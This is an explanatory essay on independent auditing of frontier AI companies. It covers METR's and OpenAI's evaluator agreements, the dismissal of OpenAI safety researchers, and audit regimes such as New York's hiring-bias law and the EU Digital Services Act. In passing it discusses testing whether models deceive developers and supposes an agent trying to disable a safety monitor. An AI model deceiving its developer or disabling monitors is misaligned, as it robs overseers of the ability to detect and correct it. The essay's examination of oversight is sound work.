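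Some assessments have not yet led to any publicly known changes. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, so there has been little time for changes to follow. SecureBio's pilot review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons was still under way in October. The private versions of the Frontier Risk Report may have led to fixes at Google or Meta, but no list of those fixes is public.

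No case shows what would have happened without the assessment. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood tested it, so the company might have found some of the weaknesses itself. Anthropic's internal reviewers might eventually have questioned the answer about training pressure. But Anthropic's staff may also have written a more careful report because they knew METR would read it, and a count of later corrections would not include that benefit.

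METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026. Either Anthropic's conclusions were sound or METR was too easily persuaded, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone. METR probably didn't simply defer to Anthropic, because it made detailed criticisms and its estimate of the speed-up was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own statement in August. But neither fact measures how many serious problems METR missed.

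Assessors could keep a better record fairly easily. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations for OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a downloadable model, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Assessors could publish both every time, and add the date of each repair and the result of a retest. Where details would help an attacker, the public version could give only the number of weaknesses found, fixed and retested. METR plans to repeat its Frontier Risk Report with any willing companies, and could start by checking how many weaknesses from the first round remain.

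## Can purpose and skill make up for weak independence or access?

An assessor can publish a record of fixes and retests only if the developer allows it. Some critics think this constraint matters more than the assessor's knowledge. In their view, auditors often know what is wrong but have a financial or personal reason not to report it. Better training would then help auditors understand problems but not make them more likely to report them.

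A simple formula shows how access, skill and candour combine:

share of serious defects that readers hear about = *v* × *d* × *s*,

where *v* is the share of defects that lie in material the auditor may examine, *d* is the detection rate within that material, and *s* is the share of detected defects that the auditor reports. Suppose a skilled team can examine material containing 80% of the defects, finds three-quarters of those, and reports a third of what it finds. Readers hear about 20% of the defects. A weaker team that finds only half but reports everything tells them about 40%. Even if the skilled team found every defect it could, readers would hear about only 27%.

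### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested the critics' view in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

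The researchers changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians went back to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors working under the new arrangement were much less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

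The experiment changed the auditors' incentives without giving them better training. Many of them could evidently have reported accurately all along, so a lack of skill was not the main problem in this case. The result is more dramatic than the one from clothing and other factories, where auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

However, the experiment doesn't show that competence is unimportant. The repeat measurements depended on competent technicians. Measuring chimney emissions is also a routine job with a numerical limit, whereas nobody has a settled method for finding out whether an AI model would deceive its developer. An honest auditor who doesn't know how to test for this will report finding nothing, even if the model is deceptive.

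The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Random assignment, for example, might achieve little without repeat measurements. The factories also had a reason to act on an honest report because their regulator could punish them, whereas a developer that volunteers for an audit has less to fear.

### The rating agencies

AI auditing might also repeat the mistakes of the credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how safe loans and bonds are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank denied the top rating it wanted would go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

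Scholl, an independent policy analyst, was responding to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Freedman wants the government to set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations. Developers that chose to be certified by one of these organisations would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the political choices about what to do with them. His scheme also addresses the problem of lenient auditors, because an organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

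Scholl doubts that this would be enough, since the government had also certified the rating agencies. He points out that FTX's accountants were fined just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron, the energy company it audited, collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Some invented figures make the two positions easier to compare. Suppose an auditor finds a serious defect, and reporting it brings a 50% chance of losing a client worth $3 million in future fees. Reporting then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone later traces a disaster to the unreported defect. With a fine of $745,000, silence costs only $74,500 on average. But if the penalty is the loss of a licence worth $50 million, silence costs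 $5 million on average, and the auditor does better by reporting the defect.

So Freedman's licence could work if the government would actually revoke it. If officials did so in only one case in five, because few other firms could do the work, keeping quiet would cost $1 million on average and would be profitable again. Late discovery weakens the deterrent further, because the people who kept quiet may have retired by then.

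Scholl also argues that customers won't necessarily demand strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to have passed a tough fire inspection, because the buyer would suffer in a fire. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people who never bought it, so a customer might prefer a developer whose auditor lets it add features quickly.

The comparison fits commercial auditors better than METR, which accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In May 2026, METR published its view that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk, but it shows that an evaluator can criticize a developer and still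 keep working with it.

### What the autumn agreements allow

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for outside evaluators. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that they had first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

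Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. OpenAI instead agreed on different terms with each of its four assessors. The table combines accounts from CNA, Clubic, Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | Access to systems and staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier one (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
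| Anthropic, tier two | More information than in tier one | Needs no approval; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, tier three (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
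| OpenAI (Apollo) | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; OpenAI approves which staff Apollo may speak to | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI (METR) | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
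| OpenAI (Transluce) | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | As for METR |
| OpenAI (Goodfire) | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined | Goodfire will publish what it learns, after any redactions |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is more open in every respect. METR has far wider access at Anthropic than anyone has at OpenAI, but Apollo has stronger publication rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic, which can block SecureBio's report entirely. A customer who reads that both companies have "independent evaluators" needs to know which evaluator examined the claim in question, and on what terms.

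The right to challenge a redaction is useful but limited. Suppose METR concludes that a safeguard is weak, and Anthropic redacts the evidence. METR can tell readers that the redaction went too far, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers then have to decide whether to trust METR or Anthropic without seeing the disputed evidence.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in June, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish that. Skill at finding such evidence can partly make up for not having OpenAI's confirmation. But if Apollo can't see those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and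 explain how that limits its conclusions.

This restriction has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. But the company decides both who may speak freely to Apollo and whether to confirm what they said. An auditor may most need the informal warnings that are hardest to prove.

Less is public about how auditors are paid. METR gets free access and tokens but no fees. Anthropic pays Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

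That arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may technically meet the financial condition. But it also sells companies help with adopting AI, and a harsh report on Claude could hurt a business partner.

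Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it is still awkward for an assessor to assess a company that might buy it.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

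Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements don't fulfil the pledge, but is glad that OpenAI chose good assessors without being forced to.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most relevant to key safety claims.

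The missing standards explain less than OpenAI suggests. Anthropic also says there are no standards, yet it had given METR employee-like access a month earlier. OpenAI's last argument is stronger, because a narrow question sometimes needs only narrow access. For example, Goodfire can look for a fault in a training run without reading anyone's messages.

A clear purpose can sometimes compensate for limited access. An auditor allowed to see only one training run can still answer a question about that run without implying anything about the others. But a clear purpose can't make up for limited access when the claim covers the whole company. One of Apollo's four claims is that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. If a researcher once noticed an agent trying to disable a monitor and mentioned it only in Slack, Apollo could examine everything on its list and still miss the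 evidence against the claim.

### Three dismissals

Auditors learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. At least two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

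Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

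Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought remaining staff would conclude from the dismissals that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a very different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation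 involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Neither account is easy to check. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence and said it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but they can't prove what its managers were thinking. It's also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that OpenAI would have treated someone less critical of the company more gently for the same breach.

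One of Korbak and Balesni's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, although with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could make audits harder whichever account is right. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe, so the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it. The private interviews METR proposes would also help, since a manager couldn't trace a remark to the person who made it.

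### What can a bank examiner do that an evaluator can't?

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it with bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks government bank examiners and embedded evaluators are fundamentally different. Examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases regulators can close it. Embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. She made these comments to CNBC, and 凤凰网 reported them in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*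 (2026).

Bank examiners often send a bank a list of "matters requiring attention" instead of issuing a formal order. Written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025) describes such findings as demands, not requests. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Leave Some Risks Unwatched, Critics Say* reports that they are not binding, but that banks' boards and executives frequently treat them as if they were. A bank that ignores one may get a worse rating from its examiners.

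Evaluators could gain some of this informal power without the authority to shut anything down. An insurer could give a developer a reason to fix defects by raising its premium for every serious finding still open after 90 days. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would go further. It would license outside assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

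Bank examiners, unlike METR, generally can't publish their findings. The testimony to the House committee accepts that recent examination reports must stay confidential, but criticizes regulators for destroying even very old ones, which prevents anyone from studying how well supervision works. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can warn customers, journalists and legislators. Whether warnings are an adequate substitute for the power to give orders depends on whether any of these people act on them.

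Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, has tested unreleased models for several developers. He accepts that evaluators have no veto, but thinks they can force a developer to make an informed decision, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, sets a higher standard. She calls an unfavourable audit that has no consequences "audit washing".

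Raji is also sceptical of METR's independence, citing alleged financial and ideological ties, personal conflicts of interest, and the recruitment of people from the companies it assesses. Joe Benton, a researcher at Anthropic, had recently left to work on embedded evaluation at METR. Former employees bring knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but they may also share the company's assumptions about what is safe. Raji does credit METR with being very open about its contract with OpenAI, which makes its limits easier to judge.

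Hill's analogy to bank examiners also has limits. She concedes that examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of getting too close to the banks. Examiners can also rely on detailed rules about what a bank may do, while frontier AI has no comparable rulebook. An evaluator who can halt a training run but has no agreed criterion for doing so might stop a safe run or approve a dangerous one. Competence and a clear criterion therefore matter more when evaluators have more power, because their mistakes would do more damage.

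### Which is scarcer, skill or access?

In a public debate in 2024, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet carry out a strong audit of a developer, and said the company was funding new evaluators to help the field grow. A METR employee conceded that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise to be available to every developer at short notice, but thought developers' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for lighter work such as going through a checklist of good practice or having someone from METR observe how the company worked.

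The developer was explaining why it hadn't commissioned an audit, and the evaluator wanted access, so each had an interest in its answer. METR did lack access at the time. According to the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had tried some informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others and had received computing credits, but had no formal commitments on access.

Later events partly support METR. In 2025 a checklist led Anthropic to correct its claim about training pressure, which suggests that lack of permission had been delaying useful work. By early 2026, four developers had let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's skills had probably improved in the meantime, but it couldn't have done this work without the developers' consent.

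Wider access then increased the need for skill and time, and even full access would achieve little if an auditor couldn't interpret the files. At OpenAI, three investigators ended up with so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents they didn't fully trust. According to 凤凰网, Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees American auditors, noted that very few people can check all three of AI systems, their outputs and how a company builds them.

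The three factors in the formula also affect one another. Skilled investigators can discover a gap in their access, as those studying the Hugging Face break-in did when they found that most of the records were missing. But OpenAI still had to agree to fill the gap. If it had refused, the investigators could only have told readers how much was missing.

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without the companies' involvement. A developer can't punish a harsh report by withholding access to such a model. But evaluators can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer trains, monitors or protects the next one, so this kind of independence is of little use for auditing the company.

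### Who else could pay?

When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). These arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor as well as who pays.

Donations let METR work without fees from developers, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors' opinions about AI can also influence which questions an evaluator asks. Customers or insurers could pay instead, as buyers do for many factory audits. An insurer that would have to cover a loss has a good reason to want accurate findings. However, Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be too widespread for insurance to work as it does for cars, where accidents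 are mostly separate from one another.

One proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a large developer at 2025 levels. A nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to rotate between companies and would have a protected way to report interference.

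Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough capable people. Embedding six assessors in each of ten developers would take 60 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $30 million a year, which a single large company's contribution could cover. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

Who should control the fund is harder to settle. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start it, but the Forum's members are the companies that the auditors would examine. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could also stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would give the government influence over auditors who might have to criticise its use of AI.

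Choosing assessors at random, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this removes the reward for being good at the job, since a careless team would get as much work as an excellent one. A weighted lottery could keep that reward while still giving the developer no say in which team it gets. Suppose three teams find 40%, 60% and 80% of the flaws planted in a test. If each team's chance of getting a job is proportional to its score, the best team gets 44% of the work and the worst 22%. The average detection rate rises to about 64%, from 60% under an equal lottery, and the fund could raise it further by excluding any team that scored below 50%.

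A common fund would stop a developer from punishing an auditor by withholding fees. The developer could still withhold access to its next model, which is the more serious threat for an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees. The fund's rules would therefore have to specify in advance what an assessor may see, whichever team the lottery picked. A developer that refused this access would still owe its contribution, and the fund could publish the refusal.

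## What do laws that require AI audits ask for, and what have they got?

A developer that refuses a fund's assessors risks bad publicity. If the law required the audit, the developer would also risk a penalty, which could weaken its bargaining power. Two laws that require audits already have a public record, one covering hiring software in New York City and the other covering large online platforms in the European Union.

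New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

### How a bias audit works

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects candidates must calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

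impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group.

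The auditor must calculate the ratios for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The table shows part of the city's example for a tool that screens CVs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
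| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last group's ratio falls below 0.8, and that group has just 17 members. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish that group's selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

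When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's measures for this reason, since employers choose their own cut-off scores.

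The rule specifies the calculation precisely but sets no pass mark. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an evaluation than an audit, because the auditor measures something without judging it against a standard.

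The city left others to act on the numbers. Job seekers could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers could press vendors for fairer ones. Both depend on employers publishing the audits and on the audits being accurate.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The city's rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The definition doesn't require any training, examination or experience.

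*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. Their backgrounds included social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. They disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some sold advice on fixing problems as well as audits, while others thought anyone who gave advice could not be an independent auditor. Some employers had another department of their company do the audit, which they considered independent.

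The interviewees also had trouble getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Auditors therefore had to persuade vendors that had no legal duty to cooperate, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented vendors from sharing the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

Even with the data, an auditor could decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, because the city's rules leave those choices to the auditor (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). An auditor may also leave out particular time periods if the report discloses this. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that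 had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of Americans are.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each problem was, and some of the researchers had taken part in the public debate over the city's rules. But the auditors had a commercial interest in the law's success, which makes their criticism more credible. The auditors also saw some benefits. One said the audits had got clients to think about responsible AI and document their systems.

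### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for published audits and notices to candidates, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers, notices from 13, and both from only 11 (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the report where the students didn't find it. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs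 an audit, but one that uses the same software with the weights reversed doesn't, as long as the score never overrules the interview.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. They asked employers to correct any errors, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the remaining three had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

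The city could have made the absence of an audit easier to interpret by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it used no tool covered by the law. An investigator could then check whether a statement was false.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but they don't know why it did so.

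An employer can rationally keep an unfavourable audit secret, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the audits are favourable. If employers publish half of the favourable audits but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones, readers will see 30 favourable audits and 4 unfavourable ones. They would think 88% of the tools were fair by this measure, when the true figure is 60%. More skilled auditors couldn't correct this, because the employer decides what to publish after the auditor has finished.

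### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

More than half of these audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study found 9 low ratios out of 386. Much of the difference could be because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count. The city's example of a CV-screening tool has 23 ratios. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The rest of the difference may come from the larger and later collection.

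The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. The rules require a count of these people, but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

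*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and their impact ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 20 instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

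Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures show that a reader often can't tell from the published ratio whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

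The rules allow auditors to use "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores would put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios would be close to 1 however biased the real tool was.

Some audits also showed signs of poor workmanship. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected most often. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to different readings of which groups to include in the comparison, so the rule may be partly at fault. Still, auditors were inconsistent even in dividing one percentage by another, which is much easier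 than testing whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even though it didn't know the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the results.

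### One problem or seventeen?

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to know that an employer had used a tool, that the law covered the tool, and that the audit was missing or defective. In 2024, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about automated hiring tools, so those calls never reached the department responsible for the law. The shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

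The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department caught at most about 6% of the problems. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but a few mistakes by the Comptroller's staff would not explain such a large gap.

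Both teams had the same documents, so the Comptroller's staff found the additional problems without extra access. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The comparison can't show whether using the workbook, more expertise or more time would have made the biggest difference.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including those on staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show how much weight an employer actually gives to a score, which a published table of ratios can't show.

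### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much wider scope than New York's law. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits of their compliance with the Act, including their obligations to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Auditing a platform's risk assessment is therefore quite similar to what METR does when it reviews a risk report from Anthropic.

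The definitions in the European Commission's audit rules show that each platform hires its own auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform must follow set steps to verify the auditor's capabilities and independence, and that the auditor must give a clear opinion on compliance. The rules therefore address competence but leave the platform to check it.

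Auditors have to give reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels used in other industries. Tremau's *The DSA Audits*, a vendor's guide, says this means independently verifying the platform's statements instead of accepting them. Nobody can check every item on a platform with billions of videos, so auditors take samples and estimate their risk of missing a problem. For example, if an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen reports of illegal content and the platform handled all of them properly, the auditor can be 95% confident that the platform mishandles fewer than about 1% of such reports.

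But the auditor first has to decide what "properly" means. Suppose a platform must act on reports promptly. One auditor accepts the platform's own target of seven days and finds that it met the target 98% of the time. Another expects a response within 24 hours and finds that the platform did so 60% of the time. Both measured accurately, but they would probably reach opposite conclusions.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that auditors avoided this kind of decision. It calls their audit criteria "hollow" because the auditors did not want to interpret the Act. When a criterion only repeats the law's wording, the auditor has nothing to measure and readers cannot compare two platforms.

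Auditors from the Big Four accounting firms also skipped some obligations because the Commission was already investigating whether the platform had broken them. They may have wanted to avoid contradicting the investigation. But compliance with these obligations was most in doubt, so leaving them out made the reports less useful.

FTI Consulting audited whether the social network X met its duties to assess and reduce risks, even though the Commission had opened proceedings over those duties. It reported that it had not seen evidence that X had assessed risks "in a robust and effective way". The Big Four firms worked under the same law, so the law alone can't explain why they didn't do the same. But this is only one audit, and it doesn't show whether FTI's auditors were more skilled, more independent or just more willing to interpret the Act.

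The first reports were due by 28 November 2024. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified opinion. An adverse opinion means the auditor thinks the platform does not comply, and a qualified one means it complies apart from stated exceptions. The platforms had hired the auditors themselves, so these results count against the view that auditors always approve the companies that pay them.

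The figure doesn't show how serious the failures were. If a single failed obligation prevents a clean opinion, most platforms won't get one. A platform with 40 obligations and a 95% chance of meeting each would meet all of them only about 13% of the time. Customers can therefore learn almost nothing from "18 out of 19" about which platform is safest, and have to read the individual findings.

The Act also requires platforms to publish figures about how they moderate content. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the auditors of 19 platforms and search engines had verified these figures and found significant problems. People wanted the figures verified because they had often questioned whether platforms' data were reliable and complete. If the auditor's check is weak, the data remain largely self-reported even though they have been audited.

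Under the European Commission's rules, the audits are one of several sources of information that regulators can use. The Commission can also investigate a platform itself, so a lenient audit doesn't stop it from pursuing a case. New York's job seekers had much less protection from a bad audit, because the department rarely noticed one.

### Rules for frontier developers

So far, frontier developers' commitments to outside assessment have been mainly voluntary. NPR reported just after the White House accord of 29 September 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models or specified how extensive they had to be. The EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

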